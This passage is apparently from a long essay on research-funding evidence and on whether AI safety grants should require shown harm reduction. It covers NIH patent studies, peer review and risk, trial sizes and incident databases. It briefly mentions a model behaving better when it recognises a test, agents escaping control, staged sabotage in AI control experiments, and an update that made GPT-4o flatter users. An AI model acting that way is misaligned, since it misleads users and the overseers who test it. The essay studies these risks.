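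Some of the remaining gap comes from the choice of innovations. The Hindsight teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons, such as torpedoes, which depend mainly on the previous version. TRACES studied new inventions such as the electron microscope, which depended on the discovery, only a few years earlier, that electrons behave like waves. Counting every event equally also hides differences in importance, since a new way of moulding a casing counts as much as the transistor, which transformed most of the Hindsight weapons.

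Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from how they defined basic research. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researcher's goal was to cure a disease. The Hindsight teams classed research that sought new scientific knowledge to solve an assigned problem as *directed*, so it was not counted in the 0.3 per cent. The same experiment could therefore count for basic research in one study and against it in the other. Basic research with a practical aim was common. In the 1976 article, 62 per cent of the papers were basic but only 41 per cent had no clinical aim, so at least 21 per cent were basic research with a clinical aim.

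Each group also reached the conclusion that suited it. The Department of Defense found that research it had directed was the most useful, the National Science Foundation found the same of research it funded, and two medical scientists found that medicine needed more science. They may all have been honest, but when the categories are this loose, researchers must make hundreds of small judgements about what to include, and their expectations will influence many of them.

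All three studies started with successes and worked backwards, which is a more serious problem for a funder. In a hypothetical field, 60 of 1,000 basic projects and 40 of 100 practical ones later contribute to a remedy. Anyone who starts from the remedies will report that 60 per cent of the contributions came from basic research, even though only 6 per cent of basic projects contributed, compared with 40 per cent of practical ones. Different figures could favour basic research. Hindsight's 0.3 per cent for undirected science would be a respectable result if the department had spent almost nothing on it.

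Later researchers have kept the same design. Chait, Lyons and colleagues studied four newer US Army weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter, all of which had reached full-scale production. Studying failures would be difficult, though. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gives the example of the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a lot of technology for other projects.

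### Remedies that came before theory, and theory that came first

Individual cases can at least disprove the strongest claims. The smallpox vaccine, for example, shows that an effective remedy doesn't always have to wait for foundational research. In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease that milkmaids caught from cows, and later exposed him to smallpox. The boy stayed well. Nobody would know what a virus was for another hundred years, but vaccination saved a very large number of lives in the meantime.

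The steam engine is the other standard example. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824. Carnot was trying to understand existing machines, so here the practical work led to the science. The example is less clear-cut than people suggest, because Newcomen's engine used atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had demonstrated in the previous century.

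A remedy that nobody understands can also stop working without anyone noticing. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two sailors with scurvy, and they recovered quickly. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in the 1790s, and the disease almost vanished. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, assuming that the acid prevented scurvy. The lime juice contained far less vitamin C, but steamships had made voyages so short that few sailors fell ill. The mistake became apparent when scurvy struck a British expedition to the Arctic in 1875. Chemists did not isolate the vitamin until around 1930.

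This is probably the most useful of the old cases for AI safety. A developer can often train a model to stop giving a harmful kind of answer without knowing why the model gave it. That reduces the harm and would satisfy a requirement to show results. But someone has to understand the cause to tell whether the fix will still work in a new model or on an unfamiliar kind of task.

Other remedies did depend on theoretical research. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Over the following decades, scientists found that it made the cells produce an overactive enzyme, and chemists developed a drug, imatinib, to block the enzyme. American regulators approved imatinib in 2001, and most patients can now live with a disease that used to be fatal within a few years. It is hard to see how improving the existing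 treatments could have led to this drug.

Work on AIDS drew on foundational research done before the disease was known. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered an enzyme that lets certain viruses copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. They were studying viruses that cause cancer in chickens and mice, and nobody then knew of any such virus in humans. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Two years later, researchers in Paris found the virus responsible by looking for signs of the enzyme. The first approved treatment, in 1987, was a drug that blocks the enzyme. Combinations of drugs followed, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

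If biologists had begun studying retroviruses only in 1981, when AIDS was first reported, many more people would have died. But Temin and Baltimore were not preparing for AIDS, so the case supports funding a broad range of biology more than trying to guess the next epidemic. It also leaves out the animal viruses that scientists studied to no practical benefit.

### Preparing for harms that had not arrived

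Asteroid detection is a closer parallel to long-term safety research, because its funders had a particular future danger in mind. No large asteroid has struck a populated area in recorded history. NASA nevertheless committed in 1998 to finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

To know whether it had found 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometre, NASA needed to estimate how many existed. Astronomers can make a rough estimate from how often they come across asteroids they already know. If 90 of every 100 they observe are already in the catalogue, then the catalogue is about 90 per cent complete, provided that the missing ones are no harder to see. NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed the target. Congress had meanwhile asked it to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by the end of 2020, but astronomers had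 found well under half of them by that deadline.

NASA could measure progress on deflection too. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to Earth. To succeed, the mission had to change the time Dimorphos takes to orbit by at least 73 seconds, and it changed it by about 33 minutes.

None of this asteroid research reduced an existing harm. The closest thing to an existing harm was the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The surveys were not looking for objects that small. Under a strict results requirement, astronomers would have had to deal with meteors like that one first, although they are harder to find and much less dangerous than larger asteroids.

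Cryptographers have also prepared for a future danger. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break the encryption that protects most communication on the internet. No such computer existed in 2016, when NIST, the US standards agency, asked researchers around the world to submit replacements for that encryption. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round and invited anyone to try to break them.

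Researchers developing cryptography to resist quantum computers first measured progress by whether proposed methods survived attacks. In 2022, one researcher broke a version of a finalist called Rainbow with a laptop over a weekend, and two others broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour. NIST published its first three standards in 2024. After that, people could measure progress by counting how many connections used the new methods. Part of the danger was arguably already present, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

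AI control experiments resemble the NIST post-quantum cryptography competition because they use separate teams to attack proposed protections. The failure of SIKE, a candidate in that competition, is a reason to be cautious about the experiments' results. The idea behind SIKE had withstood eleven years of scrutiny before researchers found an attack that could break it within hours.

AI safety researchers have a harder problem than the astronomers or the cryptographers. Astronomers know how an asteroid will move, and watching it does not change its path. Cryptographers know quite precisely what Shor's algorithm could do. Nobody can describe as exactly how a future AI system might escape control, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

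### Research that seeks both understanding and use

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, thought that Vannevar Bush had been wrong to treat understanding and usefulness as opposite ends of a single scale. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he asked whether a researcher seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether they have a use in mind.

| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
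| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| Does not seek it | Cataloguing particular facts out of curiosity | Thomas Edison's electric lighting |

Pasteur studied fermentation partly because a manufacturer in Lille was having trouble making alcohol from beet. His work helped establish that microbes cause fermentation and disease, and showed winemakers how to stop wine from spoiling. Stokes argued that governments should put more money into research like this, which people tend to overlook when they class research as either basic or applied.

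Like Pasteur's work, most foundational AI safety research seeks both basic understanding and practical use. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted to understand what a judge could learn from a debate, but they also wanted people to be able to supervise AI. Bush's argument therefore fits the field slightly awkwardly, because he was defending scientists who had no practical purpose. Project Hindsight may support the field better, although many people read it as an attack on basic research. Among the scientific events it traced, directed basic research took a median of nine years to be used in a weapon's design, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

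The nine-year figure does not deserve much weight here, because it comes from successful military hardware, whereas a company can deploy a software change within days. But if dangerous AI systems may arrive in about a decade, the long delays that Comroe and Dripps found are a reason to doubt that undirected research will help soon enough, and also a reason not to postpone research that might help in time.

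MIRI's mathematicians also had a use in mind, so their Agent Foundations work would belong in Pasteur's quadrant too. Unlike them, Pasteur could check his ideas against vats of fermenting beet juice and find out fairly quickly whether he was wrong. A funder who likes Stokes's idea should therefore ask what researchers can test their work against, as well as what it is for, because they can always add a sentence about practical benefits to a grant application.

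Hindsight does not support making funding depend on demonstrated harm reduction. Over 85 per cent of the technological events it studied happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem, so its lesson for funders is to find researchers a well-defined problem. The Defense Department did not require researchers to reduce some other harm before funding them. Many of the weapons in the study were also meant for a nuclear war that had not happened.

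When Jenner, Newcomen and Lind put practice before theory, a failure would have done limited damage. A useless vaccine would have harmed one boy, and a bad engine would have left a mine flooded. Where the damage from AI failures is similarly limited, people may well learn faster from trial and error on existing systems than from theory. But if a failure could not be undone, nobody would get a second attempt, and a history of successful inventions cannot show how likely such a failure is.

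Histories like these also can't show how often foundational projects lead to practical results. Measuring that requires starting with the grants, including those that produced nothing useful, and tracing what followed, as economists have done by linking research grants to later patents.

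## Statistical studies of research grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of life science research. It keeps records of its grants, including those that produced nothing useful, and US patents list relevant scientific articles. Economists can therefore start with a grant and check whether any later patent cites the research it funded.

### Practical aims and later patents

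Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, looked for direct and indirect links between patents and 365,380 grants that NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007. A link was direct if the grant holders patented an invention themselves, which American universities must report when public money paid for the work. It was indirect if a company's patent cited an article that the grant had supported.

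Direct links to patents were found for 30,829 grants, or 8.4 per cent, and indirect links for 112,408, or 31 per cent. Some grants had both, but even if every grant with a direct link also had an indirect one, at least 81,579 grants contributed to a company's patent without producing one of their own. A funder who judged grantees only by their own inventions would have counted all of those as failures. About 5 per cent of grants produced an article cited in a patent for a marketed drug, and fewer than 1 per cent led directly to such a patent.

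Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "basic" research, so Li and colleagues used four definitions to compare it with applied research. Three relied on software that matched each grant's summary to the standard list of medical subject headings, and the fourth came from NIH's administrative records.

| What made a grant more applied | Share of grants | How often companies' patents cited the work |
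|---|---|---|
| The summary matched at least one disease | 50% | 35%, against 30% for other grants |
| The summary matched the heading for humans | 49% | Almost exactly as often as for other grants |
| NIH had asked for applications on that topic | 24% | About as often as for other grants |
| The research used more complex organisms, such as rodents or primates instead of viruses or worms | Only grants without a disease focus | Slightly more often than for simple organisms |

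The largest difference was therefore five grants in every hundred. For patents on approved drugs, grants without a disease focus did about as well as disease-focused grants. Links between drugs and the grants without a disease focus took longer to appear, but they were still increasing when links from disease-focused grants had begun to level off.

Li and colleagues found that basic research led to patents nearly as often as applied research, which counts against the view that basic research is a luxury. They also found little evidence that basic research is much more useful, which Vannevar Bush's followers believed and many readers thought Comroe and Dripps had shown. They do not claim that either kind is better, and they suggest that the distinction may not help funders much.

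The measurements are also too rough to establish a small difference between basic and applied grants. Patent applicants cite articles partly to satisfy patent law, so a citation does not prove that the article influenced the invention. The method also misses research that reached a company through a second article or through a scientist the company hired. The study compares only basic and applied proposals that NIH had judged good enough to fund, so it cannot show what would happen if a funder greatly expanded either kind.

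The study classified grants as disease-oriented by their subject, whether or not the applicant had ever helped a patient. It therefore tests the value of having a practical aim, which is a much weaker requirement than having achieved a practical result.

### The effect of extra money

A link between a grant and a patent does not show that the grant caused the patent. NIH and drug companies may both put money into a field because it looks promising, and the companies might have made the same inventions without public research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, dealt with this problem by using an oddity in how NIH chooses grants:

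1. A committee of scientists scores all the applications in one scientific field, such as cell signalling, whatever disease they concern.
2. NIH turns those scores into ranks within the committee.
3. The institute responsible for a disease, such as cancer, collects its applications from all the committees. It funds them in order of rank until its money runs out.

An application's chances depend partly on which other applications its committee receives. Of two equally good cancer applications, one might rank fifth in its committee and the other seventh because the second faced stronger applications on other diseases. Near the funding cutoff, this difference can decide which one gets a grant.

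The economists defined a research area as one disease studied through one scientific field in one year. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. If luck decides the outcome for these applications, about half of those from any research area should succeed. An area's windfall is the difference between what it received and what would be expected by chance.

The economists' worked example uses a narrower window, in which cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications worth $2 million apiece. Each area can expect $5 million. The institute funds two applications from cell signalling and three from tumour physiology, so cell signalling gets $4 million and tumour physiology gets $6 million, although their applications have the same average score and rank. The economists then compared later patents in areas that received more than expected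 with those in areas that received less, after adjusting for scores, ranks and numbers of applications.

This method works only if windfalls are accidental, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Areas with a windfall in one year were no more likely to have one in the year before or after. Among funded grants near the cut-off, those with better ranks did not produce noticeably more articles or patents.

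Public money might replace what companies would have spent, so Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents that drew on similar science, whether or not NIH had paid for it. If NIH money had only replaced private money, this total would not have risen. It rose by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that does not rely on windfalls gives a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more likely to credit funding with patents that resulted from a field's promise.

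About half of the patents mainly concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for. An extra $10 million produced an estimated 1.4 patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for others. The economists estimated these figures separately, and they add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so the exact split means little. The simpler comparison found more patents for the intended disease (2.7) than for others (2.3).

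If Congress had judged cancer research only by progress against cancer, it would have missed about half of this benefit. A funder who judges AI safety research only by its effect on one named harm could make the same mistake. But supporters of a results requirement can also cite the finding. Research funded to fight one disease helped with others, so research funded to reduce present harms might also help with later ones. How much it would help depends on whether the harms share causes, as cancer and ageing both involve cell division.

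### Long grants and early failure

Manso's theory implies that funders who want scientists to explore should tolerate early failure and reward later success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this idea using the careers of biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, supported chosen scientists for years at a time, let them change direction and forgave early failures. NIH grants had shorter terms and required scientists to say in advance what they would produce, and a scientist whose project failed would struggle to get a renewal.

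The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The economists estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career stage and earlier publications. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists.

They also compared changes over time instead of totals. Suppose an HHMI scientist went from two highly cited articles a year to five after the appointment, while similar prizewinners went from two to three. The estimated effect would be two articles a year, because one of the three extra articles would probably have appeared anyway.

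HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more articles than the comparison group, and almost twice as many that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more articles that, after an adjustment for age, were cited less than their least cited article from before their appointment. The economists saw this as a sign of risk-taking, since scientists who were merely better than their rivals ought to fail less. That interpretation is slightly generous, because failures rose by about the same proportion as total output, so the average article was no more likely to fail. The scientists' move towards newer topics is better evidence of risk-taking.

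The main weakness is that HHMI's judges may have selected scientists using information missing from the data, such as an unpublished discovery or the quality of an idea, which the weighting cannot adjust for. Comparing changes over time does not solve this if the judges were good at picking people who were about to do their best work. HHMI scientists also received generous funding and expert feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from patience.

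HHMI gave this freedom only to selected scientists. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* describes how HHMI judges applicants' past science instead of their proposed projects, which lets them try unconventional ideas without first persuading a panel that each one will work. The study therefore supports trusting people who have already shown ability. This is close to the test of competence that Karnofsky proposed for the Singularity Institute, and very different from requiring a biologist to have already cured someone.

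Past success can also be a poor guide when applicants are closely matched. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, published in 2019, compared young scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. Those who missed were more likely to leave the NIH system. But among those who stayed, 16.1 per cent of articles in the next five years were highly cited, compared with 13.3 per cent for the narrow winners. This could be partly because less able or less determined scientists had left, although the difference remained after an attempt to correct for this. The result is not enough to conclude that rejection is good for scientists, and the comparison does not cover applicants whom reviewers ranked far apart.

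### Preliminary results and novel ideas

Many funders expect applicants to present preliminary results, which are early findings suggesting that the proposed project will work. This is the closest ordinary science comes to requiring results for each project. In interviews reported by *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, successful applicants described doing far more than a small pilot. One said that "you practically have to have half the grant done" before getting the money. Some felt that this slowed them down and kept them from exploring new areas. Such interviews can show how applicants respond to the requirement, but not whether it leads to better or worse science.

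In a 2016 paper, Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues reported an experiment at a leading American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 experts 15 proposals to assess from a pool of 150 short proposals about one disease. They measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined subjects that earlier articles had not. Experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, the university offered these grants so that researchers could produce preliminary data for later NIH applications. The experts marked down novel ideas even in a competition where applicants had little reason to have data. Dropping the demand for preliminary results might help novel proposals but would probably not remove the whole disadvantage. The experts could also have been right to mark these ideas down, because the experiment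 did not establish what the rejected ideas would have achieved.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study of the European Research Council, in which applicants with a record of risky research won grants less often than others, even when their work was highly cited. A study of a Swiss programme similarly found that scientists whose earlier work was novel received lower ratings and fewer awards.

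Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) examines the renewal of more than 100,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2015. Renewals are especially relevant because reviewers can see what a scientist did with the first grant. The measures of risk included whether a grant's articles had extreme results, good or bad, and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. NIH renewed risky grants much less often than safer ones, after adjustments for the scientist, the grant and the institution. The gap was larger in newer areas of research and for less experienced scientists. Some of the riskier grants may have had faults that the data do not record, but such faults are unlikely to explain the same pattern across every measure.

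One reason for this caution is that a funder often cannot tell a bold project that failed from a lazy one, as *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) shows with a formal model. Another is how reviewers combine their judgements. In an experiment with invented proposals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, reviewers' views of the risks dominated their overall scores. NIH reviewers score several qualities separately and then give an overall score, with no fixed rule for combining them. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) registered a field experiment to test whether different ways of scoring would expose an aversion to risk.

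A funder might try to solve the problem by paying for the preliminary work, as NIH does with small exploratory grants. But *Fund behavioral science like the frameworks we endorse* points out that, as of December 2021, these $275,000 grants had a lower success rate than NIH's standard grants, which provide up to $2.5 million for a full project.

Australia's medical research funder took a different approach with its Ideas Grants, telling reviewers not to penalise applicants for having no preliminary data but allowing them to consider any data that applicants supplied (NHMRC, 2025). The second instruction partly undoes the first, because applicants compete for limited money and favouring those with data disadvantages the rest.

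Preliminary results can also mislead reviewers. *The mysterious case of the disappearing pilot study* found that researchers never published nearly half of the pilot studies of health behaviour programmes they had presented at conferences. If researchers are less likely to publish disappointing pilots, the published ones will make a method look better than it is.

Across the full range of funded NIH grants, those with better review scores tend to produce better results, according to research that Azoulay and colleagues cite in their patent study. The scores are much less useful for separating good applications from slightly better ones. *Fund behavioral science like the frameworks we endorse* cites an analysis of more than 100,000 grants in which scores between the 3rd and 20th percentiles (lower is better) were a poor guide to later publications and citations. A funder could reasonably use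 early results to reject weak proposals without expecting those results to identify the best ones.

### What carries over to AI safety

Patents would be a poor measure of AI safety research. Patent offices generally refuse patents on abstract mathematics, so a patent count would leave out the proof about debate between AI systems. An AI company can adopt a published safety method without patenting anything or citing the article. A patent count would also include work that mainly makes AI more capable.

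Even where patents are common, allocating grants by patent counts can misdirect money. About 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from more than 60 per cent of grants at NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, but from 20 per cent at its institute for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn that this gap partly reflects how easy it is to invent things in each field. A funder that relied on these figures would neglect many people with mental illness.

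Patents also differ greatly in value. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, found that patents funded by the US government but owned privately made up about 2 per cent of the total but explained roughly 20 per cent of medium-term swings in productivity. A simple count of safety papers or tools probably would not reflect such differences in value either, since one widely used method could matter more than hundreds of others.

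AI safety funders would struggle to repeat the NIH studies even with a better measure. A researcher needs about 1,400 grants of each kind to distinguish success rates of 35 and 30 per cent, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most AI safety funding is also very recent. Only about 20 per cent of NIH grants from the early 1980s had produced research cited in a patent within ten years. AI companies can adopt new methods much faster than drug companies, but many of the grants made in 2026 have hardly begun.

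The windfall method also requires a strict ranking with a cut-off. Coefficient Giving's staff use their own judgement, so an outsider cannot assume that luck separated the last project they funded from the first they refused. A funder could create the necessary conditions by drawing lots among applications it finds hard to rank.

The finding that basic research does nearly as well as applied research may not hold in AI safety either. NIH's reviewers work in established fields with accepted methods and decades of results, whereas Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people qualified to assess MIRI's mathematics. Foundational AI safety projects chosen by less reliable reviewers could easily do worse than the basic research in the NIH data.

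HHMI's approach is also difficult to copy in a field where few people have long records. *Breaking the gatekeepers*, a 2025 opinion article, contrasts biology, where researchers in their fifties and sixties increasingly dominate, with AI, where beginners often lead. It cites Alex Krizhevsky, who was a graduate student in 2012 when he led work on AlexNet, the image recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom. A funder who insisted on a long track record would have rejected him. If the disadvantage that Azoulay and Greenblatt found for newcomers in new areas also exists in AI safety, a strict demand for early results would make it worse.

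The strict rule would probably burden applicants more than the medical grant requirements that researchers already complain about. Applicants for medical grants have to produce preliminary data only on the project they hope to pursue, whereas reducing an unrelated harm first could take longer.

It is more reasonable for funders to ask for early results on the project itself in AI safety than in much of biology, because many AI safety experiments are cheap and quick. A researcher with a new way to monitor agents can often try it on an openly available model within weeks.

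## How a reduction in harm could be demonstrated

Testing a monitor on an openly available model can show that the monitor catches misbehaving agents in a laboratory, but a strict funder would want to know whether fewer people were harmed. To show this, researchers have to measure the harm that occurred and estimate how much would have occurred without their remedy. The table lists the main ways to do this, from most to least convincing.

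| Design | What it measures | What it can miss | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | The difference between users who get one of two versions by chance | Very rare harms, and any that nobody thought to record | Whoever runs the system |
| Staged release | The difference between users who have the new version and those still waiting for it | Differences between early and late users | Whoever runs the system |
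| Before-and-after comparison | The change in a harm's rate after an update | Anything else that changed at the same time | Usually the company |
| Incident counts | Harms that somebody reported | Unreported harms, and how much people use the system | Public databases, with further reports held by companies and regulators |
| Benchmark scores | How a model does on a fixed set of tests | Whether the same thing happens in real use, and whether it hurts anyone | Anyone who can run the model |

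### Randomised trials and staged releases

AI companies often run randomised comparisons, called A/B tests, but mostly to find out whether people like a product. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of ChatGPT users. It measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. The results were good, so OpenAI released the update, although some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the company had no pre-release test for this behaviour and that its A/B tests did not detect it.

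A randomised trial works much better when researchers measure the harm itself. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Some practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some with neither. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, reports that the ordinary tutor improved practice results by 48 per cent and the safer one by 127 per cent. But once the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary one did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had a tutor. The safeguards largely prevented this loss. This is a very clear demonstration of reduced harm, but the harm was mild and affected average grades. A thousand students would be far too few to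 study a rare harm.

In a staged release, some users get the new version first, and the company compares them with those still waiting. If the company chooses the first users at random, this is almost as good as a randomised trial. If it starts with paying customers or a single country, the groups may differ for other reasons. The stages also have to last long enough for harm to appear. OpenAI finished releasing the April update within two days, so it had no comparison group left when its staff recognised the problem two days later.

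### How many conversations a trial needs

Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a safeguard halves it. Researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement (80 per cent power), and only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference if the safeguard does nothing. The number of conversations they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

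Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.000005, the fraction is about 600,000. Multiplying it by (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, gives about 4.7 million conversations in each group. The researchers would expect about 47 harmful conversations in the group without the safeguard and 23 or 24 in the group with it.

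Detecting a halving of any rare harm requires an n of roughly 47 divided by p₁, so a harm ten times rarer needs a trial ten times as large. A big company could run such a trial. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Even if each user had only one conversation a week, the whole trial would use about 1 per cent of a week's conversations. Hardly any university or nonprofit runs a service of that size.

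A real trial would probably have to be larger, because conversations with the same person are not independent. Researchers would also have to find the harmful conversations. Suppose an automated detector catches every harmful conversation but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In the group without the safeguard, it would flag about 4,700 harmless conversations along with the 47 harmful ones. Halving the number of harmful conversations would barely change the total flagged, so people would have to read the flagged conversations.

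### Harms that nobody has observed

The formula requires a baseline rate, p₁. If a harm has never occurred, researchers have no rate to enter. The required sample also grows without limit as p₁ approaches zero. There may never be a baseline for a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

Trials that find no harm still give some evidence about how high the true rate could be. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 in 1,000.

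If AI agents completed a million tasks without one escaping human control, the upper limit on the escape rate would be three per million tasks. Companies could run a billion similar tasks and have up to 3,000 escapes without contradicting that result. If researchers added a safeguard and saw no escapes in another million tasks, the limit would be the same, so they could not tell whether the safeguard had any effect.

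The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. Both assumptions are doubtful if a model can tell that it is being tested. AI control researchers get a baseline by having a model attempt sabotage, which makes failures common enough to count. But a funder would have to relax the results requirement to accept this baseline, because a staged failure has not harmed anyone.

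### Before and after an update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results close to what a strict funder would want, because it concerns a serious harm and includes estimates from real conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be over a million people. After it updated the default model and added other safeguards, responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines became an estimated 65 per cent less common.

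Other measurements also showed an improvement. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about self-harm found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test, 91 per cent of the new model's answers were acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5, so failures fell by about 61 per cent. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but this disagreement is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

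None of these figures measures whether fewer people hurt themselves. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the fall measured in real conversations cannot be credited to one change. The company wrote the guidelines, held the conversation data and calculated the results. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm with a later safeguard. That result comes from internal tests that imitate high-risk conversations, and the company published no rate from real use.

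A funder would also have to decide whether to measure the rate of harm or the total. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
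| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The rate of harmful responses fell by almost half while the total number rose by two-thirds. The rate is a fairer test of safety researchers, who have no control over how many people use chatbots, but the public has more reason to care about the total. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. They also draw on tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult and described as unrepresentative of ordinary use, so the numbers of harmful responses are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues gave their conclusion, that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, a probability of only 59 per cent.

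### Why incident counts are not rates

The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where incident reports have helped make flying much safer (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Members of the public submit cases, mostly from news stories, and editors review them. By 2025 the database contained over 1,000 incidents, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). A rising count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. To turn the count into a rate, researchers would need to know how often people used the systems and what share of harms was reported.

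Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for harmful chatbot responses about self-harm and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One entry can describe a single person or thousands of conversations. When they estimated the number of harms in each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so a company can make its record look worse by publishing figures about a harm. In a similar database run by the OECD, the researchers found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general reports.

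News coverage is also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. Drug regulators have long had the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. Their guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

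New incident-reporting laws will help only a little. The European Union requires some AI providers to report serious incidents, but the authorities do not have to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Incident reports can show that a harm exists and sometimes how it happened, which helps in choosing what to study, but they are poor evidence that a remedy worked.

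### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are easier to use because anyone with access to a model can run them. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how far safety scores reflected a model's general capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 per cent means an identical order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score as less safe.

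| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, a task used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
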